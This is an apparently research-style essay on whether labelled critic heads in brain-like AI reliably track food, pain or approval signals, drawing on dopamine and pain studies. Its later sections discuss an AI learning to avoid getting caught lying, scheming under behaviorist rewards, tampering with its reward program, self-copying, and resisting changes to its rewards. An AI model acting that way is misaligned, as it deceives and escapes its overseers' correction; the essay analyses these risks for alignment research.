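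The delayed activity also matters for learning. Mice came to prefer a flavour paired with water in the stomach to one paired with salt solution, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after each drink. These findings are the clearest sign in mammals that food and water have partly separate dopamine signals. However, the neurons responded to what food and water had done to the body, so they resemble innate signals more than a critic's predictions. The researchers also silenced dopamine neurons in general, so the experiment doesn't show that the water signal trains its own critic.

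Predictions look much less separate. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded more strongly to one tone also tended to respond more strongly to the other, although this relationship accounted for only 25% to 30% of the variation between neurons.

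The size of the responses depended on need. In hungry mice, the average peak response to the food tone was almost three times as high as the response to the water tone. In thirsty mice, the response to the water tone was more than three times as high as the response to the food tone. When the researchers artificially activated hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, the response to the food tone more than doubled, while the response to the water tone hardly changed. The weights in Reward Bases should behave this way. But a shared signal for overall value would also grow for food when an animal is hungry, so the result doesn't show that the values are separate.

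Dopamine neurons' responses to food and company also overlap. In *Overlapping representations of food and social stimuli in VTA dopamine neurons*, Willmore, Minerva and colleagues (2023) presented mice with sweetened condensed milk and with unfamiliar mice. Of 411 neurons, 32% responded only to food, 7% only to a male mouse, and 14% to both, compared with about 10% expected if the responses were independent. The overlap is therefore greater than chance but modest, and the sizes of the two responses correlated at only 0.29.

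One of their findings doesn't fit well with Reward Bases, under which hunger should increase only the weight of food. In hungry mice, the share of neurons that responded to both food and other mice rose from 10% to 29%. Willmore and colleagues suggest that hunger may make dopamine neurons more excitable in general. Another possible reason is that the same sliding platform delivered the milk and the mice, so a hungry mouse may have reacted to any arrival as possible food. The platform can't explain all of the overlap, though, because the correlation fell only to 0.23 when the researchers controlled for each neuron's response to an empty box.

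Recordings from 2026 suggest that whether brains keep separate predictors depends on the rewards being compared. *Antagonistic Coding of Energy Intake and Energy Expenditure by VTA Dopamine Subpopulations* (2026) reports that dopamine neurons respond in opposite ways to food and voluntary exercise, but not to food and water. The neurons also became tuned to whichever reward the animal currently prioritized. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) reports that activating hunger neurons increased dopamine responses to food but not to a plastic tube. Responses to a new chocolate-flavoured food were modest at first and grew once the mice had experienced it, so the increase depended partly on learning.

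### Separate channels in fruit flies

Dopamine neurons are most clearly divided by reward type in fruit flies. As Millidge and colleagues describe, different dopamine neurons in the fly respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. They connect to the mushroom body, a learning centre divided into compartments. Within each compartment, dopamine neurons and output neurons connect mainly to each other. The output neurons could therefore hold one value for each type of reward, and the dopamine neurons could carry the corresponding prediction errors. This would match the simplest version of Reward Bases almost exactly.

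Evolution produced separate channels of this kind in the fly, but mammals may not have kept them or evolved them again. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021) notes that mammals' dopamine neurons also vary in their responses, often according to which part of the striatum they connect to. But the differences it reports in mammals mostly concern good and bad events, novelty, threat and movement, which would be of little use for telling hunger from a wish for company.

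### The case for a single currency

The basic argument for a common currency is that an animal, like any agent that chooses between plans, has to rank its options on one scale. Much of the evidence fits this view. Dopamine bursts follow monkeys' preferences between different kinds of reward. All 19 neurons in the juice and banana experiment responded to overall value, and most neurons in the mouse experiments with tones responded to both food and water. A burst can also add value without being tied to a particular reward. When researchers used light to activate a monkey's dopamine neurons after it saw one of two equally rewarded objects, the monkey learned to choose that object more often.

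A single measure of reward can also depend on need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) defines reward as a move towards the body's ideal state. Salt is therefore rewarding to an animal that lacks it and punishing once the animal has enough. A single prediction error reproduces dopamine's changing response to the taste. A single pathway might also switch between rewards. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) found such a switch in songbirds, whose error signals became tuned to a partner's responses during courtship.

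Neurons can also respond differently to cues when there is only one kind of reward. Suppose the critic's estimate is a sum of contributions from features of the situation, such as a shape in a picture or the animal's position in a maze. Each of N dopamine neurons might receive the contribution of one feature, Vᵢ, and an equal share of the same reward, r:

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

These errors add up to the ordinary prediction error. The neurons would respond differently to cues but similarly to rewards, a contrast that Willmore and colleagues think may be a general principle of the dopamine system. Such a neuron would be better labeled "red circle" or "left turn" than "food". Reward type explained the juice and banana recordings better than the individual pictures did, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but a test with five pictures is weak.

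The argument from choice is strong, but it supports a single total only when the brain makes a decision, and Reward Bases also produces one. The wide spread of dopamine doesn't rule out separate values either. Millidge and colleagues point out that dopamine reaches an effective concentration only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where a neuron releases it. A single neuron's endings cover on average 2.7% of the striatum on one side of the brain, so different regions could learn from different errors.

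The salt lever and the near-zero correlation in the monkey are harder to explain with a single currency. The mouse recordings make it unlikely that most dopamine neurons predict just one reward. Dopamine neurons in mammals probably carry some information about particular rewards, mixed together, while other brain areas separate rewards more clearly. In *Optogenetic and chemogenetic approaches reveal differences in neuronal circuits that mediate initiation* (2023), for example, researchers activated cells in rats' central amygdala that had earlier been active during either feeding or social contact. The rats worked harder for food when the feeding cells were activated and less hard when the social cells were.

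This arrangement would fit Byrnes's model of the brain, which has a single prediction of valence, better than it fits his proposal for AI. A better test would track the same dopamine neurons while an animal went from hungry to thirsty, to see whether each cell kept its own mixture while the weights changed. Mamaligas and colleagues could not do this because their view of the brain shifted between days and they could not reliably match the cells.

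## What keeps a label true during training

Mammals' dopamine neurons seem to mix their signals, but a programmer can train each critic head on exactly one. Even so, a head named "food" at the start of training may not predict food later. Its outputs begin as random numbers, and they come to fit the name only because the real food signal keeps arriving and training uses it to correct the head's weights. Anchoring is the degree to which these corrections come from the real signal rather than from other predictions.

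Byrnes compares the Thought Assessors to teaching assistants who begin by handing out marks at random, and the Steering Subsystem to a professor who steps in when a mark is far off. The Steering Subsystem can be a simple circuit because it only has to recognise the right answer afterwards. Once an animal has had a shock, for example, it is obvious that the predictor for freezing should have been active. A Thought Assessor could drift a long way if the Steering Subsystem rarely checks its output, or if the Steering Subsystem uses that output to decide what the right answer was.

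### Learning from its own predictions

In Byrnes's scheme, a head defers to its own prediction when no real signal is available, so a wrong prediction can become its own training target. Suppose the approval head outputs 6 for the idea of telling a certain joke, but the joke is really worth 2. Each time the agent has the idea, there is a probability p that it tells the joke and gets a real reaction. Otherwise the target is 6, the head already outputs 6, and nothing changes. If the head corrects a fraction α of any error, its average error after n repetitions is

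eₙ = 4 × (1 − αp)ⁿ

With α at 0.1, the error lasts much longer when real reactions are rare:

| Chance of a real reaction (p) | Repetitions until the error halves | Error after 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 1.46 |
| 0.01 | 693 | 3.62 |

In the last row, a programmer checking the head's training errors would see zero 99 times out of 100 and might conclude that the head was excellent. A reader of Byrnes's posts pointed out another way for a head to match its own later output. A predictor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead could swing up and down every 0.3 seconds and never register an error. Byrnes accepted this but doubts that a slow-learning predictor would start to swing while its inputs stayed the same.

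The same reader worried that a predictor that gets a real signal for only one second a week would hardly learn. Byrnes replied that real signals usually last for several seconds, and that the brain may replay important events from memory, for instance during sleep. Programmers can do the same by storing each real signal and training the head on it repeatedly. If they replayed each reaction in the last row nine more times, the error would halve after about 106 repetitions instead of 693. However, the head may then learn too much from a few unusual events, and the stored events reflect an older policy.

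Ordinary TD learning has a milder form of the problem, because each target includes the critic's estimate of what comes next. Programmers can reduce its effect by waiting for n real rewards before using an estimate:

target = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV

If the estimate V is wrong by 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is wrong by 4.5 when n is 1, by 1.7 when n is 10, and by 0.03 when n is 50. But with n at 50, the agent has to wait 50 steps to learn anything from a thought, and many other things affect the rewards in that time. The targets therefore vary more between attempts, and the head needs more examples to average out the variation.

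An agent's choices can also keep it from receiving the real signal. If the pain head overestimates how much a plan will hurt, the agent avoids the plan and never discovers the mistake, whereas it discovers an underestimate when it tries the plan. The errors that remain will therefore tend to be overestimates. David Burns, for example, might have stayed afraid of heights if his teacher had not sent him up a ladder. Programmers can make an agent try plans that it expects to go badly, but some of those plans will actually hurt it.

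Byrnes wants the signals to shape the agent's desires, but he doesn't want the heads to match the signals perfectly, because an agent whose values matched them perfectly would be drawn to seizing control of the signals. He therefore regards the right amount of correction as an unsolved problem.

### Forecasts that produce their own evidence

Frequent correction doesn't help much if the prediction has changed the signal meant to correct it. Psychologists have measured this with pain. AAU's *The More Pain You Expect, The More You Feel, New Study Shows*, a university news release, describes an experiment by Marieke Jepma, Tor Wager and colleagues. They taught 34 people to associate one symbol with low heat and another with high heat. According to *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, the participants learned this from pictures of thermometers, so they had not yet felt any heat after the symbols.

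The researchers then applied painful heat to each person's forearm or leg while scanning their brain. The symbols now had nothing to do with the temperature, but people still reported more pain after the high-heat symbol. A pattern of brain activity that normally accompanies physical pain was also stronger, which makes it less likely that people were only adjusting their answers to fit the symbol. Feeling more pain then led them to expect more the next time they saw that symbol.

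Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, found a similar effect without teaching people anything beforehand. Their 111 participants felt heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C, watched videos of people in pain, and mentally rotated objects. Before each trial, they saw ten dots that supposedly showed how earlier participants had rated it. The researchers had placed the dots at random around a high or a low value. People gave higher ratings after high dots in all three tasks, whatever the real intensity. The effect faded a little over three days of testing but remained substantial.

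Their model of these results separates two causes. The first is that the experience itself is a blend of the real stimulus S and the expectation E:

felt intensity = (1 − ω)S + ωE

The average ω for pain was 0.21. If someone expects a pain of 7 and the heat alone would cause a pain of 5, they feel 0.79 × 5 + 0.21 × 7, or 5.42. Their error is 1.58 instead of 2, so they learn about a fifth more slowly than they should, but their expectation will still eventually reach 5. A biased experience can stop correction altogether only if ω is 1, in which case the heat would make no difference to the pain they feel.

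The other cause is that people learned more from errors that agreed with the dots than from errors that contradicted them. Suppose the heat merits a rating of 3, 5 or 7 at random, and a person corrects 30% of each error that agrees with the dots but only 10% of each error that contradicts them. Their expectation settles at an average of 5.8 after high dots and 4.2 after low dots, although the true average is 5. More experience will not close this gap. Yazdanpanah and colleagues found such a difference in learning rates in all three tasks.

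People do not always get stuck like this. *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* (Hird, Charalambous and colleagues, 2025) analyses two experiments with about 30 people each. A number from 2 to 8 announced the strength of each electric pulse. The researchers told participants that the number was always truthful, but half of the 2s and 8s were false. In the models that best explained the ratings, people revised what each number meant based on the pulses they received. One participant hardly revised the numbers at all, while another soon relied mostly on the pulses. Anchoring may therefore vary a lot between people, even with the same sensor and the same evidence.

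Attention may also matter. *Opposing Effects of Expectancy and Somatic Focus on Pain* (Johnston, Atlas and Wager, 2012) found that paying attention to the body reduced pain and partly cancelled the effect of expecting it, especially when people expected a lot of pain. This could be because attention gave the real sensation more weight, but the experiment showed only that people felt less pain, which doesn't necessarily mean they felt it more accurately.

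These experiments measured conscious expectations, which may not be the same as the outputs of Byrnes's Thought Assessors. But his model allows the same loop because a stress predictor can trigger the stress hormones it predicts. The head's label would remain true in a narrow sense, since the hormones do rise. However, the signal would reflect the agent's expectations as well as its circumstances, so it would mislead an observer who took "stress" to mean that something stressful was happening.

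Programmers can mostly prevent this in an AI by taking the training signal directly from the sensor, before any prediction has affected it, and using the same learning rate for welcome and unwelcome errors. However, heads trained this way can't forecast reactions that the agent produces itself. For example, a head trained only on a temperature sensor could predict overheating but not panic.

### Signals without a sensor

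Sensors in the skin and mouth detect heat and sugar, but no organ detects another person's approval. The innate circuitry therefore has to infer it from other evidence, including learned predictions. Byrnes's 2024 sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggests how it might do this.

Suppose a colleague, Zoe, looks up at someone and smiles. Innate detectors for faces and eye contact switch on a flag in that person's brainstem or hypothalamus, which marks that they are thinking about another person. The flag draws their attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of their own body, so any feelings represented in their cortex at that moment are ones they associate with Zoe. A predictor that has learned to recognise the person's own pleasure now responds to these feelings. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's output as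 Zoe's pleasure. It makes this rewarding if Zoe counts as a friend and unpleasant if she counts as an enemy, and the effect is stronger if the encounter seems important. Since Zoe was looking at the person, the reward usually comes when she is pleased with them in particular.

In this account, the predictor is trained on a reliable signal, the person's own pleasure. Byrnes proposes that it learns only while the person is attending to their own body, and stops learning when the brain uses it to judge somebody else. If Zoe's smile was sarcastic, the approval signal is just as strong, and nothing from her nervous system will later correct it. The person's world model may correct it indirectly by learning from her later behaviour that she smiles like that when she is annoyed. The approval signal can then be no more accurate than the person's understanding of other people. An approval head trained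 on it would have the same faults, plus its own errors in predicting the signal.

The label "approval" is also less reliable than "pain". Byrnes thinks that the same circuit produces compassion, since it makes other people's pleasure rewarding whether or not they are thinking about you. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room will mostly learn to want admiration, while someone with the opposite pattern will mostly learn to care how others feel. A single head trained on this circuit would therefore need a different label in each of them. *Social drives 1*, a later post, divides the circuit's output into four streams of reward: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. The programmers of a similar AI would have to calculate each stream separately before they could train a head on it.

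Byrnes calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he is much more confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors. But approval would be harder to anchor than pain even if he had the circuit wrong, because any circuit would have to infer it. Judging by where the signals come from, food is probably the best anchored of the three:

| Signal | Where it comes from | How often it can correct a head | What can distort it |
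|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Sensors in the mouth and gut | At every meal | Hunger and nausea |
| Pain | Sensors in the skin and organs | Only when something hurts, which the agent tries to avoid | Expectations |
| Approval | Learned predictions about other people | At most social encounters | Expectations, and misreading people |

Approval could rank higher on the list for an AI if people regularly told it what they thought. But they can't do so at every moment, and they may be too polite or may not have noticed what the AI did. Developers of language models therefore tend to collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to imitate them. If they freeze the reward model, its scores keep the same meaning while the critic learns, but the reward model's mistakes also remain. If they keep updating it, they must keep collecting judgements, and the critic's heads have to adjust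 to each change.

### Credit for whatever was in mind

A head can receive an accurate signal and still connect it to the wrong thing. In Byrnes's model, the brain attributes a signal to whatever thought is active when it arrives, so timing matters. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the brain learned immediately, thinking about Swift would make them jumpy from then on. Byrnes thinks an innate reflex first forces their attention onto the spider and the fear predictor learns only afterwards, so they become nervous about spiders, cobwebs and perhaps a certain corner of the basement.

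Programmers could copy this by delaying each update until the agent has turned its attention to the likely cause. But they would need a built-in detector for that cause, and a spider is much easier to detect than a tactless remark.

Credit assignment also follows what Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers." Suppose a friend always brings cake, and the food head learns to output 2 whenever the agent thinks of this friend. Later they start meeting in a café and eating cake there. The head already predicts 2 because of the friend, so there is no error, and the café gets no credit. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. If the agent then plans to meet the friend in a library, the food head will output 2 even though nobody will eat anything.

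How long this mistake lasts depends on the design. In a textbook TD critic, the absence of cake counts as a reward of zero, so the estimate starts to fall on the first visit to the library. In Byrnes's scheme, the absence of food may not count as evidence. If it doesn't, the head's own prediction stands until an innate circuit overrides it.

Labels have a worse problem when two signals always occur together. If the friend praises the agent every time they share a cake, the food head and the approval head can learn to respond to exactly the same things. Both will predict accurately, but an observer who sees the food head's output rise will have no reason to think the plan is about food rather than praise. Programmers can fix this by arranging meals without praise and praise without meals. This takes extra training, and they can't separate every pair of signals. For instance, it would be hard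 to teach a robot about damage that never affects its performance.

A different approach is to limit the inputs each head receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that came before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that came before nausea, but they do not easily learn to freeze at the taste or feel sick at the sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives input from the part of the cortex that represents tastes, but not from the parts that represent sights and sounds, so it can learn to associate nausea only with tastes. The neurons that represent a taste stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, so the predictor can still link nausea in the afternoon to the taste of lunch.

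Such a restriction speeds up learning by ruling out most of the wrong causes in advance. Programmers could likewise prevent the food head from using any information about who is present. The head would then stop wrongly predicting food from the friend's presence, but it also couldn't learn that one friend reliably brings cake. Byrnes accepts this kind of loss, arguing that a more accurate predictor doesn't necessarily make the whole system work better.

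Restricting a head's inputs can also change what its label means. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes two predictors of physical arousal in someone whose boss is a bully. One uses visual input and learns that the sight of the boss is stressful. The other uses the brain's representation of feelings, so it responds when the boss seems stressed. Both would have the label "arousal" because the same signal trained them, but an observer could learn how the person will feel from the first and how the boss seems to feel from the second. A useful label would therefore include the head's inputs as well as the signal it was trained to predict.

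### Leaks between parts of the network

Sharing a network with the rest of the agent reduces the computation that critic heads need, but it also makes them less stable. Suppose the approval head multiplies one number in the last shared layer by 2, and that number is 1 when someone smiles, so the head outputs 2. Learning to play chess then changes the shared layer, and the number becomes 1.5 for the same smile. The head now outputs 3, although neither its own weights nor the value of the smile has changed. The approval signal will soon correct this error if the agent meets smiling people every day, but the error will remain if the agent spends the next month playing chess.

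A more direct threat arises if the policy takes the heads' outputs as input and programmers let the policy's training change the heads. Training would then adjust the approval head both to predict approval and to help the policy earn reward. The head might learn to output 4.0 when a door is on the left and 4.1 when it is on the right. An observer who read either number as "about 4" would be right about approval, but would not know that the head was also helping the agent find the door.

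Researchers have found this kind of leakage in concept bottleneck models, which estimate named features of an input and then classify it from those estimates alone. Such a model might estimate a bird's wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then use only those estimates to identify the species. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the estimates can contain information beyond the features they are named for. They trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second model could use these two outputs to tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even for digits that were neither 4 nor 5. The extra information was in the exact probabilities, because the network was not equally sure that a 7 and an 8 were not 4s.

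Leakage should be a smaller problem for Byrnes's design than for a bottleneck model. In a bottleneck model, all the information about the bird that reaches the final classifier has to pass through the named features, so training strongly favours encoding extra information in them. In Byrnes's design, the policy can get the position of the door directly from the world model, so the approval head doesn't have to carry it. Common algorithms also update the policy without changing the critic. Soft actor-critic, for example, uses the slope of the critic's output to improve the policy but holds the critic's weights fixed during that step.

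Critic heads are harder to check in one respect, though. People can tell whether a wing is blue by looking at the photograph, but the correct output of an approval head depends on what the agent will do next and changes as the policy improves. If the output moves from 4.0 to 4.1, a programmer may not be able to tell whether the cause is a leak or a better forecast.

Rounding the outputs would remove most of the hidden information, but it would also hide small differences between plans that sometimes decide which one the agent picks. Programmers can also block the policy's training from changing the heads, but this would give up any improvement in play that those changes would have brought. The shared layers could still change, which would alter the heads' inputs. OpenAI's precaution with most of its monitoring heads would not prevent this either, because it only stopped the heads from altering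 the rest of the program.

To prevent that as well, programmers could freeze the shared layers, but then the heads could not benefit from anything the agent learned later. They could instead give each head its own network, but each extra head would then require much more computation. If each network were as large as the original, adding one head would double the total computation.

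## What labels mean in new situations

Even if the programmers have dealt with drift and leaks, and every head has been accurate about everything the agent has met so far, the plans they most need to understand are ones the agent has never tried. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised January 2026), Byrnes says that a critic evaluates a new idea, such as an invention or a plan to kill the agent's operator, by matching pieces of it to older thoughts that led to real signals. He considers this process fraught because coming up with new ideas is the essence of intelligence, and a critic is most likely to be wrong about new ideas.

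### One history, two forecasts

Many different functions can fit the same history of rewards and still disagree about the future. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the programmers take away 10 points whenever they notice that the agent has lied, and they train a head labelled "lying" on this signal. If they notice every lie during training, the head could learn either of two functions:

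| Plan | Penalty for lying | Penalty for getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| An honest answer | 0 | 0 |
| A lie the programmers are sure to notice | −10 | −10 |
| A lie with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery | −10 | −0.01 |

The functions agree on everything in training but differ by a factor of 1,000 on the well-hidden lie. An output of −0.01 from a head labelled "lying" would be a correct prediction that the agent would get away with the lie, but an observer would naturally conclude from it that the plan was honest.

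In practice the programmers will miss some lies, which makes the problem worse. If they miss 5 lies out of 100, a head that predicts a penalty for every lie will be wrong 5 times. A head that predicts a penalty only for getting caught can be right every time, provided the agent can tell which lies the programmers will miss. Training reduces errors, so it favours the second kind of head. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that more careful monitoring won't solve this, because it will never catch everything.

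Byrnes argues that the head could learn an exception to "don't lie" if the evidence supports it, even though the rule without the exception is simpler. Programs like MuZero can already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he also doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an agent to learn the rule about getting caught first, because other people's annoyance is directly visible. This is plausible, but he has no experiment to support it.

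Programmers could also set traps that look like safe opportunities to break a rule, then punish the agent when it does. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, not that he should stay, so he will still leave if a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Traps may likewise only improve the head's forecasts of when the agent will get caught.

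Part of the problem is the label. The programmers can only penalise lies they notice, so "caught lying" would have been more accurate, and nobody would then mistake −0.01 for a sign of honesty. But a better label can't remove all the ambiguity, because any signal's history is also consistent with an agent that likes the signal itself rather than what the designers hoped it would measure.

### Inner alignment

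Byrnes imagines a very powerful AI that comes up with a plan, and heads that show almost no risk of the plan violating human norms. He says that whether people can trust this reading is essentially the question of inner alignment. In his sense, an agent is inner-aligned if its critic's estimate of a plan matches the reward that the plan would really bring. It is outer-aligned if the reward function gives high rewards for what the designers intended and low rewards for what they didn't. An agent with both properties would be trying to do what its designers had in mind. (Other researchers introduced these terms in 2019 for a different case, in which a search process such as evolution produces the whole learning agent.)

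The same definition applies to a single head. The approval head's label is reliable for a new plan only if the head's output matches the approval signal that the plan would produce. An observer therefore can't use the label to check whether the agent is inner-aligned, because trusting the label already assumes that it is.

Experience later corrects a wrong estimate for most plans, but Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that for some plans the correction comes too late. If the agent copies itself onto outside computers or edits its own reward function, the people who might have used the corrected estimate may no longer be in control.

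### The tampering dilemma

Perfect accuracy would create a different problem. Suppose the approval signal comes from a program that scores people's reactions to the agent from −10 to 10. The agent thinks of a plan to make the program always output a million. A perfectly accurate approval head would give this plan an enormous value, so the agent would want to carry it out. If the head gave it a value near zero, its forecast would be wrong, and the agent would be inner-misaligned by definition.

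Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Byrnes thinks a wireheading AI would be dangerous as well as useless. It would expect people to shut it down and repair the program, so it would have a reason to seize control of its surroundings first.

The dilemma also means that the more accurate head can be less useful to an observer. The head that outputs a million is correctly labeled in the narrow sense that it predicts the approval signal, but it would mislead anyone who took "approval" to mean that people would be pleased. The head that outputs zero predicts the signal badly but gives a better idea of what people would think.

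Byrnes would judge each update to the critic by whether it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designer intended, rather than by whether it makes them more accurate. An update that makes the agent like the idea of secretly hacking its own Steering Subsystem would improve its predictions, but Byrnes calls it a bad update that programmers need to prevent, though he doesn't yet know how they could.

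This is a sensible standard for an agent's motives, but it preserves the label only by changing its meaning. A head's output has an exact meaning because it predicts one known signal. If programmers block some of its updates, it predicts that signal in some situations and reflects their intentions in others, so an observer has to know which updates they blocked. The programmers also need a way to recognise thoughts about tampering, although labels were meant to avoid the need to decode thoughts. They could train another head to detect tampering, but they would then have to trust that head in new situations.

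In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers blocking updates more generally. He distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. If someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, their beliefs change but their desires don't. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they want to do it again. An AI has to keep learning about the world, but programmers could pause updates to its desires before those desires came to match the flaws in its rewards.

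Byrnes thinks pausing all such updates after a set time is too crude, because the agent may learn "don't get caught" from the first one. If only some are paused, what the agent ends up wanting may depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on the random numbers at the start of training. If the updates continue, people can at least examine the reward function and work out what would score highly. Byrnes says the choice looks like "pick your poison" and doesn't recommend either option.

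### Knowing about a reward without feeling its pull

An agent can know that tampering would bring a huge reward and still not be tempted. Byrnes is similarly indifferent to cocaine because his Thought Assessors have learned little from reading about it. An AI might understand that tampering would raise its approval signal to a million, but its approval head could still assign the plan almost no value because the AI has never tried anything like it.

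In this case, the head's error protects the agent from temptation, at least until it tampers once and learns what happens. But the agent may still want to control its rewards for other reasons. One reader asked whether such an AI would let people change its reward function, since it would have no first-hand experience of the consequences, and then argued that it wouldn't. An agent that values winning a video game will avoid an enemy it has never met if it can foresee that the enemy would defeat it. Similarly, an AI that wants to cure a disease can foresee that new rewards might make it abandon the work. Byrnes agreed that an AI that cares about future outcomes would normally want to control its own rewards. Knowing that a plan will bring something the agent already values strongly motivates it, even though knowing that the plan will bring reward may motivate it little.

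Agents can also preserve this kind of error on purpose. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. A low value for smoking would correctly show that he doesn't want to smoke, but it would poorly predict how his brain would respond to nicotine. Some people with alcoholism go further and take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes describes this as editing the reward function to agree with the value function. Programmers would be glad if an AI protected good desires this way, but it could also protect bad ones.

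### When a concept falls apart

A head responds to concepts in the world model, and those concepts can change even if the head doesn't. Researchers call a major change of this kind an ontological crisis. Byrnes gives the example of a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then loses their faith. Similarly, an AI might want to do what its programmer wants while believing she has one consistent set of wishes, then learn that her wishes conflict, depend on the context, and come from a brain made of neurons.

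Suppose an "obedience" head outputs 5 whenever the concept "what the trainer wants" is active. As the AI learns more, it replaces this concept with two others, "what she asks for" and "what she would be glad of later". The head might respond to either, both or neither. An observer would still see a number labelled "obedience", with no sign that its meaning had changed. The trainer's feedback would eventually retrain the head, but the agent might act on important plans before then.

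Nobody can predict when such a change will happen. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, while people have trusted it with more and more autonomy. It then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and stops valuing people over rocks.

Labels can make this danger hard to notice, because people interpret them using their own values. Byrnes points out that "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they rely on their moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI without those feelings has only the associations it learned from familiar cases. If a new plan fits some of these and conflicts with others, the AI might form a preference almost at random, or it might dislike every option and do nothing. It might also develop new concepts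 that it is indifferent to.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was less worried, because models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. The commenter also argued that people get much of their morality from culture and reasoning instead of innate instincts, and that those instincts did not stop people from accepting slavery for most of history. Byrnes anticipated the point about language models in his post. He doesn't think the strange cases people ask them about are truly new, because their training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

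A brain-like AI could read the same text, but if the cocaine example generalizes, reading would change its world model much more than its heads. Byrnes expects mistakes about concepts to be blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. Others expect an AI to go wrong gradually, or to bring about a future that is good but not as good as it could have been.

### Searching for mistakes

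An agent that compares many plans will tend to choose one that its critic overrates. Suppose every plan is really worth 5, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate:

| Plans compared | Average error for the chosen plan | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | +1.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | 8.2 |
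| 1,000,000 | +4.9 | 9.9 |

This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, occurs even though the critic is right on average. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. If the critic greatly overrates one plan in a million, an agent that considers ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, while an agent that considers a million has a 63% chance. A head's accuracy on typical plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the plans a powerful agent chooses, which are the ones an observer most needs to understand.

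The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents whose goal is to make plans that an evaluator rates highly. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about doing so, and in the other, he comes to care about what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first, both boys act the same way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans that involve the teacher more highly, so the boy who cares about her ratings starts spending time near the gym.

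When this boy becomes far more intelligent, he discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle would earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a trick. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand a similarly intelligent agent trying to fool it.

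Another researcher replied that giving the boy the right values is also difficult. He might come to value challenges instead of hard work, and take harder and harder courses while his grades fell. An AI meant to value diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds because its trainers once mistook a picture for a diamond. Even an AI that did value diamonds might look for ways to make them with fewer resources. It would then have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and could end up exploiting a flaw in its own concept of a diamond. Turner accepted that an agent can be wrong about what it values, but he held that an agent that values diamonds tries to avoid these mistakes, while one that wants high ratings looks for them.

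Turner's argument doesn't rule out labelled critics, because an agent that compares plans needs some way to evaluate them but doesn't have to want high evaluations for their own sake. Turner says that a person who considers a few plans and follows their gut feeling isn't making the mistake he describes. In Byrnes's account, an agent can use its food and approval heads to choose a dinner because it wants the dinner, without caring about the heads' outputs.

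The optimizer's curse still applies, and it becomes stronger the more widely the agent searches. One motive can also steer the agent toward thoughts that another motive wrongly values. In Turner's example, a desire for luxury leads someone to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase would help the economy, so that it also appeals to their altruism. An observer might then see a high output from the "altruism" head for a mainly selfish purchase.

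### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's 2025 argument about scheming starts from the lying example. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, as a point for winning at chess does. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible, because the rewards don't penalize undetected misbehaviour. His argument covers brain-like AI and any language model that gets most of its competence from reinforcement learning. He concludes that the reward must depend partly on what the agent is thinking.

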